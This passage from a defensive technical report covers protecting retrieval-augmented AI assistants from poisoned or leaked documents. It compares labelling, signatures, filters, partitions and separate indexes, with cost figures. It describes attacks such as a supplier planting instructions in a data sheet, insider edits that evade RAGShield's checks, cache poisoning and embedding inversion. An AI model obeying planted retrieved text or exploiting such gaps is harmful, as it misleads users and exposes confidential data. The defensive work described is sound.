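Most of the following steps adapt that guidance and the two military models to retrieval.

1. **List every way that text can get into each source.** The list should cover people with edit rights, web crawlers, contact forms, synchronised folders, accounts that software uses, and the assistant itself if it can save files. The source gets the trust level of its least trusted writer. A folder's name is a poor guide. Newhouse and colleagues (2023) accept location as evidence of what a document is only where the company controls what goes there, which rules out most shared drives.
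2. **Label each document when it arrives.** Details such as the author and origin become harder to recover later. Newhouse and colleagues advise companies to reclassify documents from other organisations even if they arrive with labels, and to keep the original label with a prefix showing whose it is. Norvik may mark its own data sheet as verified, but the manufacturer should still file it as outside text.
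3. **Give every chunk both of its document's labels.** Otherwise a passage loses its history when the software cuts it out of the page.
4. **Give derived text the highest sensitivity and the lowest trust among its inputs.** A summary of the Norvik contract and the data sheet is confidential and outside. Departmental limits add up as well. In Sandhu's example, a document that combines salary and medical information carries both labels, and only someone cleared for both may read it.
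5. **Keep unlabelled documents out of every index.** Assuming the worst on both scales seems cautious, but it would make an unknown document searchable alongside confidential mail. It is safer to hold the document back until somebody has classified it.
6. **Reclassify when something changes.** A merger plan becomes public on the day of the announcement. A reviewed folder drops to staff level as soon as somebody gives the whole company edit rights, even if nobody has changed a file yet. The company also needs to control and log changes to the labels themselves, since an attacker who can edit a label doesn't need to get past the boundary.

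Steps 3 and 4 tend to label documents as both sensitive and untrusted. One confidential paragraph makes a 50-page manual confidential, and one quoted outside email makes a long internal thread count as outside text. Biba foresaw this problem in a version of the low-water mark that lowered the level of documents, where careless use would eventually bring everything down to the lowest level in the system. A company could label sections separately, but Newhouse and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of classification.

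The company therefore needs a way to move text back. Sandhu mentions systems in which secret information may reach a lower level only through a special sanitising process, as an exception to the normal rules. For derived text, a named person could check a summary against reliable documents and then approve a higher trust level. In the *ConfusedPilot* example, Bob's planning paper would have inherited the low trust of Eve's report and could have entered the reviewed index only after somebody checked the sales figures.

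*Data Classification Practices* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an email tool that reads the sensitivity label on an attachment and prevents the sender from giving the email a lower one. An equivalent rule for write trust would cap an email's trust level at that of its least trusted content. A reply that quotes an outsider would therefore count as outside text unless the software could reliably remove the quotation.

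### How far to rely on the labels

Companies can label documents by hand or with software. Newhouse and colleagues (2023) note that manual labelling depends on each person's understanding and is hard to keep consistent at a large scale. Software can search for keywords, match patterns such as card numbers, or use a machine-learning model trained on examples. Newhouse and colleagues consider machine learning the most capable of these methods, but say it needs a comprehensive set of examples and can be complex to manage.

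The 2026 demonstrations show how much sensitivity labels depend on the rules a company writes. Four commercial tools scanned the same 25,884 files of invented patient records. ActiveNav's tool labelled 12,431 of them as high for privacy and 10,363 as high for health information. Trellix's tool, which set levels by the number of sensitive items it found in a document, labelled files with private information as medium and files with health records as low. Each tool applied its own definitions, so neither was necessarily wrong, but a company that used both could send the same record to different indexes.

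Newhouse and colleagues (2026) did not include error checking in their project, so the demonstrations provide no accuracy rates. They suggest measuring accuracy by running the classifier on files whose contents are already known, starting with a small batch. A company should also check a random sample of its real documents by hand. If it finds no errors in 300 documents from outside sources, the true error rate could still be about 1%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For the fictional firm, which has 400,000 chunks from public or outside sources, that could mean around 4,000 chunks in an index that is supposed to exclude them.

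An average error rate also understates the risk from someone who is trying to cause errors. Norvik could fill its data sheet with salary terms and confidentiality notices, and a classifier that looked only at content might file it with the firm's own secrets. Software can reasonably judge sensitivity from the text, but write trust should depend on how the document arrived, which the author can't change by rewording it. The data sheet would then stay apart from the reviewed contracts even if its sensitivity were misclassified.

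### When Copilot ignored correct labels

A correct label protects data only if the software enforces it. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails that users had labelled confidential. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft identified the fault on 21 January and began rolling out a fix in early February. Microsoft blamed a code error that let Copilot pick up labelled messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were unaffected. According to GMX, this happened even where a company had also set up a data loss prevention policy, which is meant to stop software from processing or sharing protected text.

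According to DIGIT, Microsoft told the BBC that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. England's National Health Service, which appeared to be affected, said that the emails had stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed. A summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), however, says that the fault led to privacy breaches. By Microsoft's account, the direct harm was small because people mostly saw summaries of their own messages.

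The fault matters more for poisoning. Microsoft's statement, like Slack's reply to PromptArmor, concerns who may read a message, but the label was meant to keep the message out of the prompt. TechRadar points out that threads in the Sent folder presumably include incoming emails. An outsider's planted instructions could therefore have reached Copilot in the same thread as the employee's confidential reply.

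The failure affected some folders and not others, so a test on the inbox alone would have missed it. To check for this, a company can put a labelled message containing a made-up phrase in every folder the assistant might search, then ask the assistant about the phrase. How firmly a system enforces a label also depends on whether it uses the label to filter a shared index or to choose a separate one.

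### Proving where a document came from

Write-trust labels are only as reliable as the company's knowledge of who wrote each document. Digital signatures can help verify this. The author's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the document and that it hasn't changed since.

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies this to RAG for government agencies. The system rejects documents without a valid signature and strips hidden text before computing the hash. It also gives each source a trust weight, from 1.0 for official legal texts to 0.1 for unknown material, and multiplies each chunk's search score by that weight. With a weight of 0.3, which Patil gives to public comments, the score of Norvik's best planted paragraph would fall from 0.86 to 0.26, below the contract clause at 0.82. The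 paragraph could still reach the prompt when no trusted document matched the question well.

Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages with 200 questions. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Attacker | No defence | Signatures and hidden-text checks | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8% | 0% | 0% |
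| Insider with a valid signature | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| Insider who also adds fake supporting documents | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Insider who edits existing documents | Not reported | Not reported | 17.5% |

Signatures stopped the outsiders but not the insiders, because a signature proves who wrote a document, not that its contents are true. Signatures also don't stop an honest employee's mistake or a thief using an employee's account. If Norvik signed its data sheet, the signature would be valid even though the statement about payment terms is false.

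The full system caught insiders' new documents by comparing them with material the agency already trusted. One of its checks flags a document whose embedding is similar to that of an authoritative document but not nearly identical. This is a crude test for contradiction, since a genuine amendment to a policy would also be similar but not identical. Patil reports no false alarms, but the evaluation used a fixed set of passages rather than a collection that staff regularly update. It was also small, and the signatures were simulated.

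None of the checks caught an insider who changed a single number in an existing document, such as 1788 to 1789. The system examined only new documents, and the edits barely altered the embeddings. Patil proposes storing a hash of every approved document and requiring new approval whenever the document changes. This would be easy for the Norvik contract, because signed contracts rarely change, but for a wiki that staff edit all day, it would mean reviewing every edit or accepting that the wiki belongs at staff level.

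The comparison with trusted material also fails if that material is already poisoned. When Patil poisoned 5% of the existing collection, 5.7% of attacks succeeded. With 10% poisoned, about 13% succeeded. A company that signed its whole archive in one batch would give valid signatures to any poisoned documents in it.

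## Choosing between filters, partitions and separate indexes

Once every chunk has a sensitivity label and a trust label, software has to act on those labels. It can remove forbidden chunks from the results after the search, exclude them during the search, or store them in a partition or index that the search does not query. These designs can give nearly the same answers in normal operation, and they differ mainly in what happens after a mistake.

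Suppose the fictional manufacturer now uses only reviewed documents to answer questions about contract terms, and the purchasing manager asks again about longer payment terms from Norvik Castings. Norvik's three planted paragraphs still score highest, followed by the contract clause and the purchasing policy.

### Filtering after the search

The easiest design to build searches everything, then has the application delete any results the answer isn't allowed to use. Here, the database returns Norvik's three paragraphs, the application deletes all three, and the model receives no documents. Norvik's text never reaches the prompt, but it still displaces the contract from the search results. Fetching ten chunks instead of three would recover the clause and the policy, but Norvik could displace them again by planting ten paragraphs.

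Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, consider filtering after retrieval the weakest of the three access patterns they compare, because the database has already returned the forbidden chunk to the application. One error in the application's code can put a merger plan in any employee's prompt. Even when the code works, the plan has passed through the application's memory and perhaps its logs.

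Deleting results can also reveal that hidden documents exist. Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, an article on vector database security for the Taiwanese site iThome, warns that users can infer this from the number of results, the response time and gaps in the list. For example, an employee who asks about a possible takeover target and gets one source instead of the usual three can infer that the others were hidden.

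This design does not restrict who can write to the index. Every ingestion job (a program that loads documents) writes to the same one. If someone steals the credential of the job that loads suppliers' pages, they can add a chunk labelled as a reviewed contract. The firm can then no longer trust its labels and may have to check or rebuild all one million chunks.

### Filtering during the search

With a metadata filter, the software sends the database a condition along with the question, and the database ranks only the chunks that meet that condition. The manager's search now returns the contract clause first and the policy second, no matter how many paragraphs Norvik plants.

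Eric tested this with three invented refund policies. Company Alpha's genuine policy gave customers 30 days to ask for a refund, an unreviewed Alpha document claimed 180 days, and company Beta's policy gave 365. Eric worded the last two to resemble the test question and kept only the top result of each search.

| Documents searched | Filter | Top result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha's genuine policy and Beta's policy | None | Beta, 365 days | 0.805 |
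| Alpha's genuine policy and Beta's policy | Alpha only | Alpha, 30 days | 0.716 |
| Both Alpha documents | Alpha only | Alpha's unreviewed document, 180 days | 0.783 |

The filter excluded Beta's policy but not the false Alpha document, which had the right company's label. A separate index for Alpha would have failed in the same way. A second condition that admitted only reviewed documents would have helped. The test used only a few documents and one question, so it shows how filters work but does not measure how often attacks succeed.

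Eric used Qdrant, a vector database whose documentation describes "must", "should" and "must_not" conditions. The database leaves out only the chunks that fail the conditions a programmer wrote. Suppose the firm wants chunks that are both reviewed and no more sensitive than "internal". If the programmer lists both requirements under "should", a chunk has to meet only one of them, so Norvik's data sheet qualifies again because it isn't sensitive.

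A programmer can also forget the filter, and the query can then return any chunk in the index. Suppose the manufacturer's software queries the index from 12 places, including the chat window, an email drafter and a nightly report, and each has a 1% chance of going live without its filter. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%.

Some databases reduce this risk by applying access rules themselves. In PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database that can store embeddings through an extension, administrators can attach a rule to a table, and the database applies it to every query. If they switch the feature on without writing a rule, ordinary users' queries return no rows. But superusers bypass the rules. The account that owns the table also bypasses them by default, so the rules don't restrict an assistant that logs in with that account.

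Eric recommends that the server use a person's verified identity to determine what they may search, and filter every query accordingly. If the model wrote its own filters, an attacker could plant an instruction to leave them out.

Filters are harder to maintain when policies change because, as Darapaneni and colleagues point out, a change means updating every chunk it covers. If the manufacturer raised 30,000 purchasing chunks from internal to confidential, a search during the update would still treat some of them as internal. All the ingestion jobs also still write to one index, so the firm has the same problem with write access and rebuilding as when it filters after the search.

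### Partitions in one database

A partition holds one class of documents in its own part of the database, and each query specifies which partition to search. A programmer no longer has to write a condition on every chunk's labels, and specifying the wrong partition exposes only that partition. What happens when a query specifies no partition depends on the product, so a designer should test that it returns an error rather than searching every partition.

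In many installations, partitions share a server, backups and administrators, and often a credential too, so Darapaneni and colleagues' claim that partitions provide "physical isolation" is too strong for those installations. Early releases of several vector databases also had no authentication, so anyone who could connect to the server could read every partition.

Write access to a partition depends on the credentials. If the job that loads suppliers' pages has a credential for the whole database, it could write to the contracts partition by accident, and anyone who steals the credential could do so deliberately. A buyer should therefore check whether the product can limit a credential to one partition and whether that limit covers writing as well as reading, because a product that advertises "namespaces" may not limit credentials at all.

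Recovery is much easier if the product can delete a single partition and limit write credentials to individual partitions. The firm can delete the partition that holds its 400,000 chunks of public and outside text and reload it from sources it still trusts, while staff keep asking questions about contracts. Without limited credentials, the firm would first have to confirm that the attacker had not written to the other partitions.

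### Separate indexes with separate credentials

When each index has its own credential, a search sent to the wrong index fails unless the software also uses that index's credential. A programmer therefore has to make two mistakes to expose an index.

This works only if the assistant doesn't hold every credential at once. If it logs in through a single service account that can read everything, four indexes protect the firm about as well as four partitions. A safer design puts a small program between the assistant and the indexes to check who is asking and what the question is for, then issue a short-lived credential for the indexes that the answer may use. A planted instruction could still make the model request the merger plans, as in GeminiJack, but the database would reject the request if the credential for a question about castings didn't cover them.

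The job that loads suppliers' pages can write only to the outside index. Somebody who steals its credential can add or delete outside text, which the firm distrusts anyway, but can't create a false contract in another index. After an attack, the firm rebuilds the outside index and has good reason to believe the others are clean, because the stolen credential couldn't write to them.

### Separate stores

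A company can go further and give a class of documents its own database, encryption keys, ingestion jobs and administrators. A flaw in the server software, a stolen backup or a dishonest administrator then exposes only that class. Only that class's jobs and administrators can write to the database, and if it is poisoned, the company rebuilds only that database.

Services that all the stores share can undo much of this. Darapaneni and colleagues note that a shared embedding service receives every query and every document. They also warn about the semantic cache, which saves answers and reuses them for similar questions. If the manufacturer put one cache in front of all its stores, the assistant could give a trainee an answer about the merger written for a director. The cache therefore needs the same divisions as the documents.

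Separate stores also need more staff, updates and backups, so they are best suited to small classes, such as the manufacturer's restricted documents.

The table compares the five designs, assuming the labels are correct and the firm still has clean copies of its documents. If somebody labelled a merger plan as public, all five would expose it.

| Design | Where the system enforces the rule | What one mistake can expose | Who can write | What to rebuild after poisoning |
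|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter after the search | In the application, once the database has returned the chunks | Any chunk in the index | Every ingestion job | Possibly the whole index |
| Metadata filter during the search | In the database, if the query includes the filter | Any chunk in the index | Every ingestion job | Possibly the whole index |
| Partitions | In the database, through the choice of partition | One partition, or all of them if a shared credential leaks | Every ingestion job, unless credentials are limited to one partition | One partition, if the attacker could not write to the rest |
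| Separate indexes and credentials | At the login to each index | Nothing if the software only names the wrong index; one index if a credential leaks | That index's own ingestion job | One index |
| Separate stores | In separate databases with separate keys and staff | One store, even if an administrator is dishonest | That store's own jobs and administrators | One store |

### What separation adds to a correct filter

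A metadata filter that is always correct returns the same chunks as a separate index. Both searches rank only the chunks that the answer may use and return the k with the highest scores. For the manager's question, both return the contract clause and then the policy, so a separate index makes the answer no safer when the filter works correctly.

There are two small exceptions. Large indexes use approximate search, so the two designs may miss different chunks. Keyword search also gives more weight to rare words, and many search engines count how common a word is across the whole index, including documents that the filter excludes. If Norvik repeated "payment terms" in hundreds of chunks, those words would count for less even in a search restricted to contracts. These shared counts can also leak information between users of the index. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM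 applications* reports that, in systems that several customers share, an attacker may be able to infer things about other customers' documents even when authentication is in place.

Separate indexes help most when something goes wrong. If a query to a shared index is missing its filter, it returns documents that should have been excluded, and probably nobody notices, because the assistant still answers and may even seem better informed. When each index requires its own credential, a query without the right one produces an error that somebody is likely to report the same day.

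For poisoning, who can write to an index may matter more than either kind of failure. A filter controls what a search can read, while a separate write credential keeps a supplier's text out of the contracts index.

Separation also makes quarantine quicker. If the firm suspected its supplier feed, an administrator could switch off the outside index and leave the rest running. With a mixed index, the firm could get the same result by changing the filter in all 12 places, but only if the labels were right.

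But separate indexes create opportunities for other mistakes. Staff have several sets of credentials to renew. A document that belongs in two indexes may be updated in only one, and a person can put a file in the wrong index as easily as give it the wrong label. A small team could be safer with one well-tested filter than with five neglected indexes. Darapaneni and colleagues report no measured error rates for the designs they compare, so a company has to judge how likely a mistake is and how much it would expose.

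### Combining filters with a partition

Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining filters with partitions. In their example, a claims officer using an insurance company's assistant may read claim 4471, because it is in her queue, but not claim 4472. Partitions offer the strongest isolation of their three patterns, but each new boundary adds storage and complexity, so a partition for each claim would be impractical. They consider metadata filters adequate for regulated data if the company can guarantee that the labels are intact. They consider filtering after the search "insufficient alone". The insurer's assistant therefore uses metadata filters, with a second filter after the search as a backstop, and keeps the restricted class in its own partition.

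Their simulation of the insurer illustrates why other safeguards can't replace these controls. Requests for documents the user isn't allowed to see got past the model's own training and the classifiers on its input and output every time. Document-level access control let only 2% through. These rates were inputs to the simulation, so they aren't evidence of how real products perform. The reasoning is still sound, because a classifier can't determine from the text of claim 4472 which officer is allowed to read it.

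How much a second filter helps depends on what it checks. If each filter let through 1% of forbidden chunks and their errors were independent, the two together would let through 0.01%. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that the rates can't be multiplied this way when two layers share a weakness. If both filters read the same wrong label, the figure stays at 1%. A better second filter would look up the document's current permissions in its source system. In *ConfusedPilot*, that would have stopped Copilot from quoting files that their owners had withdrawn.

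The comparison covers only who may read a document. For poisoning, the authors rely on other measures, such as recording who added each document and reviewing text from outside. At the manufacturer, a separate partition for restricted documents would protect the merger plans but leave Norvik's data sheet in the same index as the confidential Norvik contract. The firm would also need to move its least trusted text out of the shared index.

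### Security guidance in 2025 and 2026

In its 2025 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, OWASP asks for databases that check permissions and for strict partitions between groups of users. It also tells companies to classify their documents and keep unalterable logs of what the system retrieves. Its instruction to accept data only from trusted and verified sources would, if taken literally, prevent a company from indexing incoming email.

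The 2025 entry does not specify whether the database should check permissions before or after it ranks the chunks. According to Eric, the new edition that OWASP (2026) published in August settles the matter. The limits on what a customer may search should be applied in the index query, not after retrieval, and the server must verify them.

Eric also lists several attacks from the new entry that the 2025 text did not name:

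- Retrieval jamming interferes with the search so that users don't get a useful answer.
- Membership inference reveals whether a particular document is in the store.
- Cache poisoning plants a false answer that the system reuses for later questions.
- Deduplication poisoning exploits the software that removes near-identical chunks, for example by making it keep an altered copy and discard the genuine one.

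Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, describes the entry's scope as unchanged. Both accounts can be right if the new edition names more attacks within the same category. The entry fell from eighth place to ninth, but this is weak evidence that the risk has declined, because OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote among practitioners and only a quarter on 7,714 collected incidents. Instructions planted in a RAG store also count as prompt injection, which stayed in first place.

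A company could follow the 2025 advice on partitions and the 2026 advice on queries while keeping everything in one database. The argument for separating the data further comes from a general recommendation in the new edition, quoted by Invicti, that companies assume the model will be fooled and build the rest of the system so that "nothing important breaks".

A much older rule is also a reason to use separate stores. Under FIPS 199, a US government system takes the highest rating of any information it holds. If the manufacturer applied that rule, it would have to protect its whole mixed index as restricted because 1% of the chunks are restricted. With a separate store, it would have to apply the strictest protection to only 10,000 chunks.

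### Why an index needs the same protection as its documents

An index often stores the text of each chunk next to its embedding, so anyone who copies the index can read the text. Some companies keep only the embeddings in the vector database and leave the text in better-protected storage, but software can recover much of the original text from an embedding, a technique called embedding inversion. These companies may therefore put the text at risk if they treat the embeddings as harmless and let an outside firm host them or take less care over backups.

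Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, summarise earlier attacks on text. One in 2020 recovered 50–70% of the words in a sentence, and another in 2023 reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages exactly. Those passages are only a sentence or two long, while the chunks in Dell's system had 512 tokens, so the 92% rate probably doesn't carry over to ordinary chunks. But an attacker who recovers only part of a chunk may still get a name or a price.

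Liu and colleagues attacked a newer type of index, which stores pictures of pages. The software divides each page into small squares and stores an embedding for every square, about a thousand per page. The attacker in their study has a copy of these embeddings and some publicly available models, but no pages or file names. The attack has three steps:

1. Identify the public model that produced the embeddings. The researchers tried 13 candidates and chose correctly in all 26,000 tests.
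2. Work out the shape of the page. Squares directly above one another tend to have similar embeddings, so the similarity peaks at intervals equal to the width of the page. This gave the right shape for 99.2% of pages.
3. Redraw the page with an image generator. The researchers had trained the generator on about 683,000 public pages and their embeddings.

They tested the attack on 2,000 pages from eight professional fields and used text-recognition software to read the redrawn pages. They also used each redrawn page as a search query to check whether the genuine page ranked first among 19,252 pages. As a baseline, they took the training page with the most similar embeddings and measured how much it had in common with the target.

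| Method | Words recovered | Numbers, capitalised words and acronyms recovered | Genuine page ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: most similar training page | 23.4% | 14.6% | 19.9% |
| Embeddings in their original order | 47.4% | 45.0% | 98.4% |
| Embeddings in random order | 8.4% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Random order, which the attacker then restores | 23.1% | 21.2% | 93.5% |
| Embeddings merged to a third of their number | 7.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

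The baseline matters because business documents of the same type share many words. The attack recovered twice as many words as the baseline and three times as many of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. In a statistical table the researchers picked as an example, 59 of 60 figures were correct. However, the attacker has no sure way of telling which figure is wrong, because the generator can produce plausible text even where it has recovered nothing.

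Storing the embeddings in random order seemed to work until Liu and colleagues trained another model to restore the order. Merging similar embeddings resisted attack better and kept 99.2% of the search quality. But the researchers did not try to recover the positions of merged embeddings, so a stronger attack may succeed.

The results also depended on which model produced the embeddings. With a second model, the genuine page still came first 70.2% of the time, but the attack recovered 7.9% of the words, well below that model's baseline of 22.3%. Both models belong to the same family, and the researchers did not test indexes from private models. A company therefore can't tell from these figures how much its own index would leak. Liu and colleagues advise protecting the index in the same way as the documents it represents.

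Separate encryption keys protect the disks and backups of a restricted store, but Darapaneni and colleagues point out that similarity search needs unencrypted embeddings. Anyone who controls the running database can therefore copy them, which is a reason to give the restricted store its own administrators as well as its own keys.

### A decision rule

The right design depends on how much harm disclosure would do, who can write to the source and how many data classes the company has to keep apart. The following rules should suit most companies, though the number in the third rule is a rough judgement.

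1. If disclosure would do severe harm and only a few people need the documents, use a separate store with its own keys and administrators.
2. If outsiders can write to a source and the assistant also searches confidential documents, put the outside text in its own index with its own write credential. This applies even if the outside text is public, because the danger comes from who wrote it.
3. For the remaining classes, use separate indexes as long as each one can have a named owner, which probably means no more than about ten. For dozens or hundreds of similar classes, such as customers or subsidiaries, use partitions and limit each credential to one of them.
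4. Where permissions differ from document to document, use metadata filters inside each index, and check the results against the current permissions in the source system.

If all of a company's documents are internal, reviewed and of similar sensitivity, it can reasonably keep one index and use metadata filters.

The manufacturer would need to keep its documents in five locations. Merger plans and disciplinary files would go in a separate store. Suppliers' documents and web pages would have their own index, and so would email from outsiders, which is both confidential and untrusted. Signed contracts and other confidential documents would go in a fourth location and the firm's internal documents in a fifth, with filters for departments and for reviewed text. To answer the purchasing manager's question about payment terms, the system would then search only the last two, neither of which contains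 Norvik's data sheet.

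## What separation costs in storage, speed and missed documents

The five locations in the manufacturer's new design hold the same million chunks as the old mixed index, so the firm needs hardly any extra storage. Storage becomes a serious expense mainly for companies that build an index for every role or user. Searching one class is also faster in a separate index than in a filtered mixed index, and it misses fewer documents. The drawbacks are that some questions need documents from two classes, some documents belong in two places, and the firm has to run five systems instead of one.

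### How forbidden chunks slow a search

Most vector databases use approximate search. A common method, HNSW, links each chunk to a few similar ones to form a graph with several layers. The top layer holds a few chunks with long links between them, and the bottom layer holds every chunk. A search works like this:

1. Start in the top layer and keep moving to the linked chunk that is closest to the question.
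2. When no linked chunk is closer, drop down a layer and carry on, until the search reaches the bottom.
3. In the bottom layer, follow links outwards and keep a list of the closest chunks found so far. When the list stops improving, return the best k.

The candidate list is longer than k because the search can follow paths that lead away from the closest matches. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) gives 50 to 200 candidates as typical for a search that returns ten results.

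If the database filters the finished list, forbidden chunks use up places in it. A user who may read 1% of the index will find about one permitted chunk in a list of 100. Han and colleagues measure this with an inflation factor:

inflation factor = chunks in the index ÷ permitted chunks in the index, rounded up

To find as many permitted chunks as before, the database multiplies the length of the list by this factor. Han and colleagues estimate the cost of a search as

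cost = a log₂(chunks in the index) + b(length of the list) + c

where a covers the descent through the layers, b the work in the bottom layer and c a fixed overhead. The size of the index matters little, because its logarithm grows slowly. The length of the list matters much more, since the computer has to fetch the neighbours of each candidate and compare them with the question. On their test computer, with 128 numbers in each embedding and 16 neighbours for each chunk, the researchers fitted a = 0.0821, b = 0.1159 and c = 2.3110. They give no unit, so only the ratios between costs are meaningful.

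Of the manufacturer's 1,000,000 chunks, 10,000 are restricted, so the inflation factor is 100 and a list of 100 candidates grows to 10,000. The table shows the formula's results for a search of each class.

| Class searched | Inflation factor | List in the mixed index | Cost in the mixed index | Cost in its own index | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (500,000 chunks) | 2 | 200 | 27.1 | 15.5 | 1.8 |
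| Public or outside (400,000) | 3 | 300 | 38.7 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Confidential (90,000) | 12 | 1,200 | 143 | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| Restricted (10,000) | 100 | 10,000 | 1,163 | 15.0 | 78 |

Han and colleagues compare index layouts using two measures. Query amplification is the average work a search takes divided by the work it would take in an ideal index, which holds exactly what the user may read. If the firm's staff searched each class in proportion to its size, the mixed index would have a query amplification of about 3.5. Storage amplification is the number of chunks stored, including duplicates, divided by the number of distinct chunks. It is 1 for both the mixed index and the separate ones, because each chunk has one class and so is stored only once.

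The ratio of 78 is a worst case. A database that has a list of the permitted chunks can skip the graph and compare the question with each permitted chunk. That takes 10,000 comparisons for the restricted class, while a graph search with 10,000 candidates and 16 neighbours each could take 160,000. According to *RedMem-Store* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the Qdrant database estimates how many chunks match a filter and scores them directly if there are few.

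The confidential class is harder to search efficiently with a filter. A direct scan takes 90,000 comparisons, a filtered graph search up to 19,200, and a search of a separate index up to 1,600. *SIEVE* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "unhappy middle" for filters like this, which match too few chunks for an efficient graph search and too many for a quick scan.

Even the worst case would hardly affect the manufacturer, whose assistant gives 20,000 answers a month, or about one every two minutes. One layout that Han and colleagues tested on a million vectors handled about 2,000 searches a second, so a search that took 78 times as long would need about 40 milliseconds. With the 1,536-number embeddings of the biomedical pipeline, it might need half a second. Speed is a weak reason for a company of this size to separate its indexes, and missed documents deserve more attention.

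### Missed documents in a filtered index

If a database doesn't lengthen the list enough, it returns fewer permitted chunks or worse ones. Researchers measure this loss using recall, the share of the k best permitted chunks that the search returns.

The list a search needs depends on the chunks near the question and not on the index as a whole. Das, Devadkar and Godbole (2026), in *Recall-Bounded Staleness for Filtered Multi-Tenant ANN Graph Indexes under Concurrent Updates*, derive a formula for systems that filter the finished list. To reach about 95% recall, the length of the list should be

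1.25 × k ÷ share of permitted chunks near the question

To return the top three chunks, the database needs a list of 13 if 30% of the nearby chunks are permitted, and 375 if only 1% are. The restricted class makes up 1% of the manufacturer's index, but a director's question about the merger will probably retrieve mainly merger documents, most of which the director is allowed to read. The inflation factor of 100 implied by the 1% share would then be much too high.

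The local share can also be much lower than the overall share, and an attacker can reduce it by planting text, as Norvik could when the application filtered after the search. Some software instead applies the filter during the search and keeps searching until it has enough permitted chunks. Li and colleagues report that this barely affects recall, but the search takes longer as the permitted share falls.

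Han and colleagues tested the unfavourable case, in which queries resemble data the user is not allowed to see, on a million image descriptors. A single filtered index had a recall of 0.90 to 0.93, meaning it missed seven to ten of every hundred correct results. An ideal index for each role had a recall of at least 0.99.

Skipping forbidden chunks while moving through the graph doesn't solve the problem, because the search may have to pass through them to reach permitted ones. In the same test, ACORN-1, a method that skips chunks this way, had a recall below 0.40. A version with more links between chunks reached 0.94 to 0.97.

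### When one filtered index is cheaper

Separate indexes lose their speed advantage when a user searches several of them. The purchasing manager's question about payment terms needs the internal and confidential indexes, and the cost formula gives 15.5 + 15.3 = 30.8 for the two searches. The manager is allowed to read 59% of the chunks in the mixed index, so the inflation factor is 2 and one filtered search comes to 27.1, slightly less than the two separate searches. For a director who is allowed to read everything, the formula gives 15.5 for an unfiltered search of the mixed index and 61.1 for four separate searches. The system can run the four at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computing work.

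Han and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for users with several roles. They kept an extra index of the whole collection and searched it with a filter for anyone allowed to read more than 80% of the data. The extra index doubles the storage. It also puts all the documents back in one place, so a company that separated its indexes for security can't use it and would have to accept the slower searches.

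### An index for every role

The manufacturer's classes don't overlap, so each document goes into only one index. If each role had its own index instead, a document would need a copy for every role that may read it, so a price list used by sales, purchasing and finance would be stored three times.

Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2026), in *HONEYBEE*, measured how quickly this adds up, using one million Wikipedia passages and collections of one million and ten million image descriptors. They invented permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles in several patterns. They compared their results with a single index using PostgreSQL's row-level security, which applies access rules to every query, and tuned the main comparison to a recall of 0.95.

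The HoneyBee method is a compromise between one index and 100. It starts with everything in one partition, then repeatedly moves roles from the largest partition into a new one. At each step it picks the role whose move is expected to gain the most speed for the memory used, and copies any documents that role shares with the roles left behind. It stops when it reaches a memory limit. All the documents for a role stay together in at least one partition, because each partition searched adds overhead.

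| Pattern of permissions | Share of documents an average user may read | Memory with one index per role | Memory with one index per combination of roles | HoneyBee against row-level security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5 times | 3.5 times | 6 times as fast with 1.4 times the memory |
| Random, up to three roles | 5.4% | 3.8 times | 75 times | 1.3 times as fast with 1.9 times the memory |
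| Job functions, up to three roles | 12.8% | 7 times | 134 times | Over twice as fast with about 3 times the memory |
| Job functions, up to nine roles | 28.5% | 7 times | 408 times | Little difference |

HoneyBee worked best where departments had mostly their own documents. Random permissions left few natural groups to split off. Where users had up to nine roles, each user could read so much that the single filtered index was about as fast as separate indexes for every role, which together used seven times as much memory. A company would need to know which pattern its permissions resemble before expecting any of these gains, and real permissions are probably messier than generated ones.

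Zhong and colleagues also report a larger gain, 13.5 times the speed with 1.24 times the memory, for searches that return 100 results. The filtered index needed a list of more than 3,000 candidates for these searches. RAG systems usually put three to ten chunks in the prompt, so the sixfold gain, measured with ten results, is more relevant.

### Faster layouts can undo a security boundary

Two other methods also build many indexes to save time. SIEVE, from Li and colleagues, uses past queries to identify which filters would benefit most from extra indexes, then builds those indexes. It was up to 8.06 times as fast as earlier methods and used less than 2.15 times the memory of a standard index. It always keeps a base index of the entire collection for queries that the smaller indexes can't handle well.

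VEDA, from Han and colleagues, sorts chunks into blocks that exactly the same roles may read. It can then copy a block into another group, which takes extra storage, or merge two blocks, which doesn't. Merging may put chunks that a user can't read into an index that the user searches, so VEDA checks permissions before returning anything from a merged index. In tests on three collections of 212,000 to 2 million vectors, with 64 to 87 roles, one index per role would have taken 5 to 15 times the storage. With 10% extra storage, VEDA was on average 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee, depending on the collection. A simpler version was nearly as fast and planned the layout in seconds instead of minutes.

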